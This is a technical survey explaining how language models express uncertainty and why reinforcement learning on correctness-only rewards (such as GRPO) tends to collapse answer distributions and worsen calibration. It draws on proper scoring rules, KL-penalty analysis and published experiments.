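# Training language models for calibrated uncertainty across their whole distribution of responses

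## Uncertainty in a model that answers by sampling

A large language model writes by sampling. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Two runs on the same question may therefore end in different answers. Calibration training is meant to make the probabilities this process produces agree with how often the model is right. These probabilities may be numbers the model writes in its response, or the rates at which it gives each answer over many runs. Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and the reward does not depend on either kind of agreement.

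Suppose someone asks a model the same factual question a hundred times. The model answers A seventy times and B thirty times, stating about 90% confidence when it answers A and about 80% when it answers B. A user who reads only one response would think the model is fairly sure of that answer, whichever it is, and would have to see the other responses to learn that the answers split 70 to 30.

### Where the uncertainty shows

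The term *policy*, written π(y | x), refers to the model as a probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. Most differences between responses do not matter to the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. They add up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning, which yields the *answer distribution*:

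q(a) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all responses y that end in answer a.

In the example, q(A) is about 0.7 and q(B) is about 0.3. There are far too many responses to compute the sum exactly, so estimating it takes repeated sampling. The standard error of the estimate of q(A) is about 5 percentage points with a hundred samples and about 14 with ten.

*Stated confidence* is the number the model writes. It takes one call to the model, whereas estimating the answer distribution takes k calls, according to the comparison of methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). But the number is sampled text, and nothing in the computation requires it to match q. The 90% and 80% in the example cannot both be right because A and B are mutually exclusive, yet no single response contains the contradiction. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues,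 2026) describes the same gap in a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model can repeat the figure correctly and still fail to produce heads at that rate.

Token probabilities are a third carrier. They take one call, plus access to the model's internals that commercial services often withhold. For a multiple-choice question answered at once with a single letter, the probabilities of the letters simply are the answer distribution. Once the model reasons before it answers, they become something else. The answer distribution averages over all the reasoning r the model might have produced,

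q(a) = Σ π(r | x) · π(a | x, r), summed over r,

whereas the token probability in any one response is only the last factor, for the reasoning that happened to come up. If seventy lines of reasoning conclude "so it must be A" and thirty conclude "so it must be B", the final token can have a probability of 99% in every one of the hundred responses. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning. They tested models that take images as well as text, with and without reasoning. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it made answer-token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while agreement across ten sampled answers stayed reliable.

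Some disagreement between the carriers is legitimate. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates the probability that the model will solve a problem, given only the prompt, from the probability that a particular answer is correct, given the reasoning that led to it. If A is the right answer in the example, the first probability is 70%. The second may be 95% for a response whose reasoning includes a sound check that rules out B.

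*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses (2026)* reports mean stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability on the same items, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The format for expressing confidence also matters. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five small Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing under a penalty for errors. The highest correlation between any two formats was 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or above, and in about a quarter of those cases the same model passed when errors were penalized.

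The best carrier depends on the task. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared them on 23 open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched accuracy best, followed by answer frequency over ten samples, verbal hedges, and stated percentages. In a free-text check of a few models, without answer options, token probabilities did worse than hedges. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured, even for identical answers, so a result for one protocol is weak evidence about another.

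### Calibration and expected calibration error

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know (2022)* gives the standard definition of calibration, which is that the probability assigned to outcomes matches the frequency at which they occur. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% probability are correct. Calibration is a property of many predictions together, so it can't be determined from the single question above, with its 70 to 30 split. Testing it requires collecting many questions on which the most frequent answer makes up about 70% of the samples, then counting how often that answer is correct.

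The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers. Here is an invented set of 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 20 | 20% | 4 | 20% | 0 |
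| 40–80% | 30 | 60% | 15 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 41 | 82% | 0.12 |

ECE = 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.12 = 0.09.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bin edges fall. For one of the signals that Ghosh and colleagues measured, ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same 842 questions.

The measure applies to both stated confidence and answer frequency. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) plotted both against accuracy for OpenAI models. They asked each of the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark a hundred times. All the models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. Accuracy rose with answer frequency for all of them, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

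### Why calibration is not enough

Of the 100 answers in the table, 60 are correct. A second model that gave the same answers and attached "60%" to every one would have an ECE of zero, because all its answers would fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy agree exactly. Its ECE would be better than the first model's, but its confidence would not help a user tell good answers from bad ones. The first model's confidence figures are somewhat too high, but a user who discards every answer below 40% removes sixteen errors and only four correct answers.

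Informativeness therefore needs its own measure. A common one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance. Confidence can also be badly calibrated but still informative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model for correctness alone on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. The model was 63% accurate, and its answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36, about the same as if it had always reported 99% confidence. Yet those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method in that comparison.

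Ghosh and colleagues found this trade-off in real confidence signals. Stated confidence, after adjustment on held-out data, had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%. Sampling agreement was more useful despite its higher ECE, because it separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, as measured by resolution, the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and overall accuracy.

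### Proper scoring rules

A single score can cover both properties. A *scoring rule* takes a reported probability c and the outcome, and returns a number; in the form of a loss, lower is better. The rule is *proper* if reporting the true probability p gives the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Two rules matter most here, with the outcome o equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

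- Brier loss: (c − o)²
- Logarithmic loss: −ln c if the answer is correct, −ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

If an answer is correct with probability 0.7, the expected Brier loss of a reported confidence c is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which equals 0.21 + (c − 0.7)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only at c = 0.7. The expected logarithmic loss, −0.7 ln c − 0.3 ln(1 − c), is also lowest at c = 0.7.

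| Report | Brier if correct | Brier if wrong | Expected Brier | Log if correct | Log if wrong | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | **0.21** | 0.36 | 1.20 | **0.61** |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

Squaring the difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome o is essential. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the plain distance |c − o| gives an expected loss of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it rewards exaggeration.

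Brier loss and logarithmic loss are both proper rules with the same best report, but they rank other reports differently. Reports of 50% and 90% tie on Brier loss, while logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit, is clearly worse for the overconfident 90% report. This difference matters when a score is used as a training signal. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) fine-tuned forecasting models under several proper rules and got measurably different forecasts, because rules with the same optimum can still lead to different learning paths when data is limited.

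Brier loss equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus resolution, plus p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the overall accuracy. If every answer in the earlier table has its bin's mean confidence, the first model's loss is 0.010 − 0.059 + 0.240 = 0.191. Constant 60% confidence gives 0 − 0 + 0.240 = 0.240, so the informative model has the lower loss despite its worse ECE.

Brier loss depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it needs a baseline for comparison. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence has a loss of 0.1875. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of fifteen commercial models on 200 such questions. The best model had a loss of 0.103, and five did worse than the random guesser.

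Both rules extend from one stated confidence to a whole distribution q over answers. The logarithmic loss becomes −ln q(correct answer). The Brier loss becomes the sum over all answers a of (q(a) − y(a))², where y(a) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest.

### What calibrated uncertainty is for

An accurate probability lets a system decide whether to pass an answer on, send the question to a stronger model or a person, or abstain. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring scheme that makes the choice to abstain explicit. A correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. An answer with probability c of being right scores c − λ(1 − c) on average, which is better than abstaining only if c exceeds λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 9, this threshold is 90%.

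Miscalibration lowers the score under this scheme. The top bin of the table has a stated confidence of 94%, which clears the 90% threshold, but its answers are right only 82% of the time. Each therefore earns 0.82 − 9 × 0.18 = −0.80 points on average, which is worse than abstaining. An operator with enough graded examples could move the threshold to correct for the overconfidence, and then only the ranking of answers would matter, but a user who takes the stated confidence at face value can't make that correction.

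The answer distribution also helps to catch errors when the model doesn't state its confidence. If A is correct in the running example and a response gives B, three further samples will include at least one A with probability 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and the disagreement flags the error. Resampling doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes every time. In an audit of answers to trivia questions, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models (2026)* found that all three further samples repeated the error for four of nine errors by a DeepSeek model and two of eight by a Sonnet model. Training that collapses the answer distribution onto one answer would make more errors repeat in this way.

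### How reinforcement learning changes the policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial. The model samples a response to a prompt, a program or another model scores it with a reward r(y), and an update to the model's parameters θ makes well-scored responses more probable. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, J = Σ π(y | x) r(y). Its gradient, the direction in which small parameter changes raise J fastest, looks impossible to compute, because the sum runs over every possible response. The identity ∇π = π ∇ln π solves the problem by turning the sum back into an average over samples:

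∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ln π(y | x) ], with y drawn from the policy.

This is the *policy gradient*. The factor ∇ln π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it.

The estimate is noisy when there are few samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)*, a textbook, explains the standard way to reduce this noise, which is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. Any b that does not depend on the sampled response leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, which makes the average of ∇ln π zero. With the baseline subtracted, training makes responses better than the baseline more likely and worse ones less likely.

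*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) takes its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of G responses and, in the form that Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, set out, gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − m) / σ,

where m is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage then takes the place of the reward in the policy gradient. Suppose a group of ten contains seven responses with the correct answer A, each with reward 1, and three with B, each with reward 0. Then m = 0.7 and σ = 0.46, so each correct response gets +0.65 and each wrong one −1.53. If all ten are right, or all ten wrong, every reward equals the mean and the prompt teaches nothing. Some versions, including the one Finlay and colleagues use, leave out the division by σ.

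GRPO compares responses, but it still uses a *per-sample reward*, meaning that r_i depends only on response i. A *distribution-level objective* depends on the probabilities of many possible responses at once. Pass@1 and pass@k illustrate the difference. *Pass@1* is the probability that one sample is correct, which equals the expected reward when correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. For a question with success probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If B is the correct answer in the running example, pass@1 is only 30%, but pass@5 is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A policy that always answers A has a pass@k of zero on that question for every k.

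## Why rewarding correct answers does not reward calibration

Correctness-only training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Its objective is pass@1, averaged over the training questions. The confidence a response states has no effect on this reward. A policy that writes "99%" after every answer receives the same reward as one that gives the same answers and writes "10%". A policy maximizes its expected reward by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, even when that answer is often wrong.

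### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

On a single prompt, the expected reward J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) is a weighted average of the rewards, so it can't exceed the highest reward. A policy that always gives the same highest-reward response reaches that maximum. For any per-sample reward, some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, although other policies may tie with it.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this result "distribution collapse". They argue that even if training sampled every possible sequence equally often and the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still put all its probability on the top-scoring sequence. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, applied the linearity argument to a reward that does not involve correct answers,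 the log-probability that a fixed fine-tuned model assigns to each token. When they used this reward to train models on writing tasks, benchmark scores mostly rose, but the text became more templated and less varied.

Linearity restricts the sampled answers, but the model can still state calibrated confidence in them. For example, a deterministic policy can answer A every time and add "70%", and this can be the best response under a per-sample reward that scores the stated number.

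### A class of questions the model cannot tell apart

Determinism does no harm on a single question with one correct answer, since a policy that always gives that answer is both accurate and calibrated. Accuracy and calibration conflict when a model treats questions with different answers alike. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, gives the example of a class of problems where the usual method leads to answer A, which is correct for 70% of them. The other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the correct answer B. The model doesn't detect the condition, so it has the same distribution of answers for every problem in the class.

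Write q for the probability of A. A sampled answer is then correct with probability

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which rises steadily with q and is highest at q = 1. The expected Brier loss, counting the error on both answers, is

0.7 · 2(1 − q)² + 0.3 · 2q² = 0.42 + 2(q − 0.7)²,

which is lowest at q = 0.7.

| q(A) | Expected correctness | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
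| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | **0.42** | **0.61** |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1 | **0.70** | 0.60 | infinite |

On this class, a calibrated policy has a pass@1 of 58%, which is 12 percentage points below the 70% of the collapsed, deterministic policy. A user who wants a single answer can still get the 70% from the calibrated policy. As Fan notes, A is still its most frequent answer at q = 0.7, so a majority vote over several samples, or sampling at a lower temperature (a setting that favours the likelier tokens), recovers the 70%. But no amount of sampling from the collapsed policy ever produces B. With sixteen samples, the calibrated policy gives at least one correct answer on more than 99% of the class, compared with 70% for the collapsed policy.

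The collapse also makes later learning harder. Even if further training would let the model detect the subtle condition, the policy gradient can strengthen B on those problems only if the model still samples B there and earns the reward.

Fan simulated this situation with twenty classes of problems. In each class, the usual method was right for between 45% and 85% of problems, and nothing in the input showed where it failed. Over 2,000 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on test problems rose from 0.490 to 0.644, while pass@16 fell from 0.817 to 0.645. The policy had converged on one answer per class, so drawing sixteen samples solved almost no more problems than drawing one. The simulation shows that GRPO reaches the collapsed optimum when such classes exist. Because Fan built the classes in, it cannot show how common they are in a real model.

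### Correctness as a Brier score plus a reward for agreement

An identity in the same paper shows how much of pass@1 is a calibration score and what the remainder is. Write a* for the correct answer to a question and L for the Brier loss of the answer distribution. Since y(a) is 1 for a* and 0 for every other answer, expanding the square gives

L = Σ (q(a) − y(a))² = Σ q(a)² − 2q(a*) + 1.

The probability q(a*) is pass@1. Solving for it gives

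pass@1 = ½(1 − L) + ½ Σ q(a)².

The sum Σ q(a)² is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer, and it does not depend on which answer is correct. Maximizing pass@1 therefore means maximizing a strictly proper score, the Brier part, plus a reward for agreement between samples equal to half this sum. In the 70/30 class, the calibrated policy gets 0.29 from each part, for a total of 0.58. The policy that always answers A gets only 0.20 from the Brier part but 0.50 from agreement, for a higher total of 0.70.

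The same split applies to the reward for one response y with answer a(y):

r(y) = [r(y) − q(a(y))] + q(a(y)).

The bracket uses the label, and the added q(a(y)) is the policy gradient's version of the agreement term. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.15 and the most common wrong answer 0.50. Then q(a(y)) adds 0.50 to the reward for the wrong answer and 0.15 to the reward for the correct one. This is harmless on that question alone, because the bracket offsets the difference and the total reward is still 0 for the wrong answer and 1 for the correct one.

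Across questions that share an answer distribution, the bracket can average to zero while the agreement part remains. At q = 0.7 in the 70/30 class, a response with answer A gets an average reward of 0.7, so its bracket averages 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. For answer B, the bracket averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The labels then no longer push the distribution in either direction, and only the agreement part, which is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, still moves it.

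You can add any label-free term to pass@1 and subtract it again, but Fan shows that only this split leaves a strictly proper remainder. Suppose the correct answers in a class have frequencies b(a), and we subtract a label-free function X(q) from pass@1. The remainder, Σ b(a)q(a) − X(q), is strictly proper only if it peaks at q = b for every b. This requires the derivative of X with respect to q(a) to equal q(a) plus a constant, which gives X = ½ Σ q(a)². In the 70/30 class, subtracting ½ Σ q(a)² makes the best q(A) 0.7, whereas a coefficient of ¼ makes it 0.9 and a coefficient of 1 makes it 0.6. Fan's training method starts from this result and removes the agreement term for most of the run.

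Some methods train almost entirely on the agreement term. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no labels and rewards the answer that most samples agree on. Fan describes the agreement term as a smoothed version of that reward. Such training can raise accuracy when the most frequent answer is usually correct, but it reinforces that answer even when it is wrong.

### Why next-token pretraining is different

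A model learns its initial probabilities by predicting the next token of existing text. The loss is the logarithmic loss, −ln p(next token), which is strictly proper. If a model can't tell a set of contexts apart, and 70% of them continue with A and 30% with B, its expected loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.7.

The two kinds of training look alike in code. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, observe that most reinforcement learning for language models uses the supervised update, a step along ∇ln π(y | x), except that the model being trained generates y. The exception changes where training ends up. Let z be the log-odds of A, so that q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the 70/30 class, the average push on z is

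- 0.7(1 − q) − 0.3q = 0.7 − q when the model learns from existing text;
- 0.4q(1 − q) when it learns from a reward for correctness.

Supervised training moves q toward 0.7 from either side, while the correctness reward pushes q up everywhere between 0 and 1. B appears 30% of the time in the training text, whatever probability the model gives it, but in reinforcement learning B earns a reward only when the model samples it, which happens less often as q rises.

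Pretraining also has limits. Because its loss is strictly proper, the best possible predictor would match the frequencies in the training text, but a trained model only approximates that predictor. Even a perfect next-token predictor would give a misconception a probability of 70% if 70% of the documents on the subject repeated it.

### Several correct answers

Linearity implies that some optimal policy is deterministic, but when a question has several correct answers, many other optimal policies are not. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that gives only correct responses is optimal under a 0/1 reward, whether it repeats one of them or spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Some papers draw too strong a conclusion from linearity. Ma and colleagues, for example, state that any optimal policy puts all its probability on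 a single response. But in their appendix they show that any distribution over correct responses has the same value, and they arrive at a single response only because they consider just the corners of the simplex, where one response has all the probability.

Policies still tend to settle on one correct answer because training reinforces the correct answers they sample most often. In a group of K samples, a response with probability π(y) appears Kπ(y) times on average, and each appearance adds the same push. Lochab and colleagues show that, under GRPO, the expected change in the logarithm of the probability ratio between two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, so the more frequent answer's lead grows at an increasing rate. They compare this to a Pólya urn, from which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. In a small simulation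 with three correct outputs, the policy settled on the one that was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, chance differences in the early samples decided which one it settled on. A correct answer that has become rare is unlikely to recover, because a response with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight samples.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the effect on tasks where a program can check both whether a solution is correct and which solution it is. They trained the model Qwen2.5-3B with three correctness-only algorithms in five domains. The probability that two correct responses contain different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. In the Python domain, the model had solved 73 of 128 held-out problems in more than one way before training, and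 after training with one of the algorithms the number was as low as 22. Their theoretical analysis agrees with Lochab and colleagues that binary rewards alone don't favour concentration.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They study outcomes, meaning final answers however the policy reached them, and show that under plain gradient ascent

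d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a_i is the reward of outcome i minus the average reward. They conclude that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimizer or regularization, even between outcomes with equal rewards. The equation doesn't support this. If two outcomes have equal rewards and equal probabilities, the right-hand side is zero and they stay equal. If the policy is always correct, every a_i is zero and nothing moves. The equation is also specific to one optimizer. With the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, the rate is a_i − a_j, which is zero for equal rewards. Collapse between equally good answers is a strong tendency of common algorithms, and the objective itself is neutral about it.

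The tendency is strong enough to need a remedy, and Sinha and colleagues propose *inverse probability scaling*. It divides the reward for an outcome o by the current probability of that outcome, treating this probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The expected update becomes

Σ p(o) · (r(o) / p(o)) · ∇ln p(o) = Σ r(o) ∇ln p(o).

The factor p(o), which made frequent outcomes grow faster, cancels. Training reaches equilibrium when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so outcomes with equal rewards end up equally likely. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p(o) as the share of responses in the group that ended in o, and sets a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes don't get enormous rewards.

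On HypoSpace, a benchmark that lists every valid answer to each problem, Gemma-3 4B found more of the valid answers when trained with this method than with GRPO. The share rose from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 10% to 61% for Boolean expressions. Each test set had only 39 to 50 problems, but the differences are large and held over five random seeds.

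A collapse among correct answers is less serious for calibration than the collapse in the 70/30 class. A policy that repeats one correct solution loses variety but is still right every time. In the 70/30 class, the policy loses answers that are correct for some of the questions, and the objective favours dropping them.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Many training set-ups subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀, and one might hope that this preserves the calibration π₀ had. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The objective becomes

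J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

and the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting π* into KL(π ‖ π*) gives an identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses:

J_β(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only at π = π*.

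The penalized objective is no longer linear in π, so its optimum keeps some randomness. Between equally rewarded answers, it keeps the starting proportions exactly, because exp(r/β) is the same for both. This is another exception to the claim that collapse is inevitable. But the optimum doesn't preserve calibration. In the 70/30 class, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the optimum multiplies the starting odds of A by exp(0.4/β). With β = 0.1, this factor is about 55, and calibrated starting odds of 7 to 3 become about 127 to 1, or 99.2% on A.

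Raising β until the distribution stays near 70/30 has a drawback. The last column of the table shows this drawback on a question that the model can tell apart from others, where the correct answer starts at 30%.

| Penalty weight β | q(A) in the 70/30 class | Correct answer that starts at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 76% |
| 1 | 78% | 54% |
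| 2 | 74% | 41% |

A penalty strong enough to keep the class roughly calibrated also stops the model from learning most of what the reward could teach it.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. They argue that this explains why penalized training keeps language models fluent and varied, because it fits the policy to a target distribution, whereas plain reward maximization optimizes for one best sequence. They also list measurable uncertainty as a benefit of keeping a full distribution.

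The Bayesian reading is sound, but its posterior is not the probability that an answer is correct. It conditions on the assumption that the policy is optimal for the reward, and β sets how strongly that assumption counts. In the 70/30 class, the calibrated prior already reflects that A is right 70% of the time. The reward contains the same fact, so the update counts it again. With β = 0.1, the update multiplies the odds of A by 55, and the optimum would put 70% on A only if the starting model had given A about 4%.

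*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a policy with such a penalty can't collapse, meaning that every answer that starts with a probability above zero keeps one. This is a much weaker property than calibration. At β = 0.1, B keeps a probability of 0.8%, so sixteen samples include it only 12% of the time.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes penalized reinforcement learning from likelihood training by the direction of the KL divergence each minimizes. Likelihood training minimizes KL(data ‖ π), which is large when the model gives too little probability to responses that appear in the data. Penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π ‖ π*), which allows the policy to miss parts of the target π*. In the 70/30 class, the direction makes no difference because the policy can match π* exactly, and π* is itself overconfident. Ma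 and colleagues and Lochab and colleagues both train on correctness alone with the weight of the KL penalty set to zero.

### The objective that GRPO implies

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so strictly speaking it doesn't maximize pass@1. Davis and Recht worked out what it maximizes instead. They show that several algorithms for 0/1 rewards follow the gradient of an average of h(p) over questions, where p is the probability of a correct response and h is an increasing function that depends on the algorithm. The plain policy gradient has h(p) = p. In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to √(p(1 − p)). Dividing by it gives h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), and therefore

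h(p) = 2 arcsin √p.

When groups are small, the function has only approximately this form. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and this constant moves the function towards h(p) = p.

The new function is not linear, so the argument about corners no longer settles the matter, and the 70/30 class needs its own calculation. Since arcsin √(1 − q) = π/2 − arcsin √q, with π here the number 3.14…, the average of h over the class is

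0.7 · 2 arcsin √q + 0.3 · 2 arcsin √(1 − q) = 0.3π + 0.8 arcsin √q.

GRPO's objective also rises with q all the way to q = 1, so it is highest when the model always answers A. Near q = 1, GRPO pushes harder towards A than the plain policy gradient does. At q = 0.99, its push on the log-odds of A is about ten times as large.

However, the objective that GRPO implies does not always lead to collapse. If three answers are each correct for a third of a class, spreading evenly over them scores 1.23, while always giving the same one scores 1.05. Full collapse occurs where one answer is clearly the most common, but may not occur where the model is most uncertain.

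If h(p) = ln p instead, the average over the 70/30 class is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is the logarithmic score and peaks at q = 0.7. Fan shows that when there are three or more possible answers, the logarithm is the only function of p, up to scale and an added constant, that leaves no label-free term. Davis and Recht give a simple procedure that follows the gradient of the logarithmic objective exactly. It samples responses until a fixed number are correct, then trains only on the correct ones. Each B question then contributes a full update however rarely the model answers B, just as it would in pretraining. However, a question the model almost never gets right requires a very large number of samples.

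With a fixed number of samples, the objective only approximates ln p. When a model is trained on the correct answers among eight samples per question, the best q(A) in the 70/30 class is about 0.71, close to the calibrated 0.70. The approximation is worse for rare answers. For a closely related estimator with groups of eight, Fan calculated the optimum for a class in which five answers are correct 65%, 20%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the time. This optimum gives the last three answers a combined probability below 0.1%.

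Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to h(p) = p. They note that if a model is flexible enough to give every question its own answer distribution, every increasing h has the same optimum, which is to always be correct. The choice of h starts to matter when the model lacks this flexibility. In the 70/30 class, for example, h(p) = p leads to 100% on A, while h(p) = ln p leads to 70%.

On a question with a single correct answer, the ideal update for inverse probability scaling, Σ r(o) ∇ln p(o), reduces to ∇ln q(a*), the gradient of the logarithmic score, so in the 70/30 class it would settle at 0.7. IPS-GRPO does not have this property if it divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. All correct responses to such a question share one answer, so the scaling multiplies every nonzero reward in the group by the same number, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels that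 number, leaving ordinary GRPO.

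## What correctness-only training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an early comparison of calibration before and after post-training. It plots accuracy against the probability GPT-4 gave each option on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The pre-trained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. That post-training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model using a second model's predictions of which responses people prefer. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) later found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and replies, harmed calibration significantly, and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. Newer models could still be better calibrated than older ones. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical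 Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 96%, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5.

Correctness-only training involves no preference data, so these results don't settle what it does. More recent measurements show that models are usually overconfident before this training and remain so afterward. ECE often still falls, because accuracy rises while confidence is already near its maximum. "Overconfidence" can also mean token probabilities that are too high, stated confidence that is too high, or an answer distribution that has narrowed too far, and training can change one of these without changing the others.

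### Token probabilities

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, in its non-thinking mode, with GRPO on a mathematics dataset and tested it on the AIME24 competition problems, with eight samples per problem. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Because ECE can fall just because accuracy improves, they also tracked *positive calibration error*, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

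It is less clear which kind of confidence rose. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but they describe the plotted quantity only as predicted confidence. For a 500-token response to reach 0.88 on the product measure, its token probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 0.9997, so the plot may instead show a per-token average or a number stated by the model.

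Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, work done at Amazon, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model directly on the correct option. They used three sizes of Qwen3, 500 training examples per task, and the probability of the final answer token as confidence. For each task they also tested on a second dataset that the model had not trained on. These are the results for the 8B model:

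| Test data | Before: accuracy | ECE | SFT: accuracy | ECE | GRPO: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (trained on) | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.3% | 0.060 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 91.6% | 0.072 | 91.8% | 0.043 | 94.4% | 0.049 |
| OpenAI Moderation (trained on) | 81.8% | 0.173 | 88.1% | 0.039 | 88.8% | 0.107 |
| XSTest (new) | 83.6% | 0.155 | 86.8% | 0.068 | 86.2% | 0.135 |

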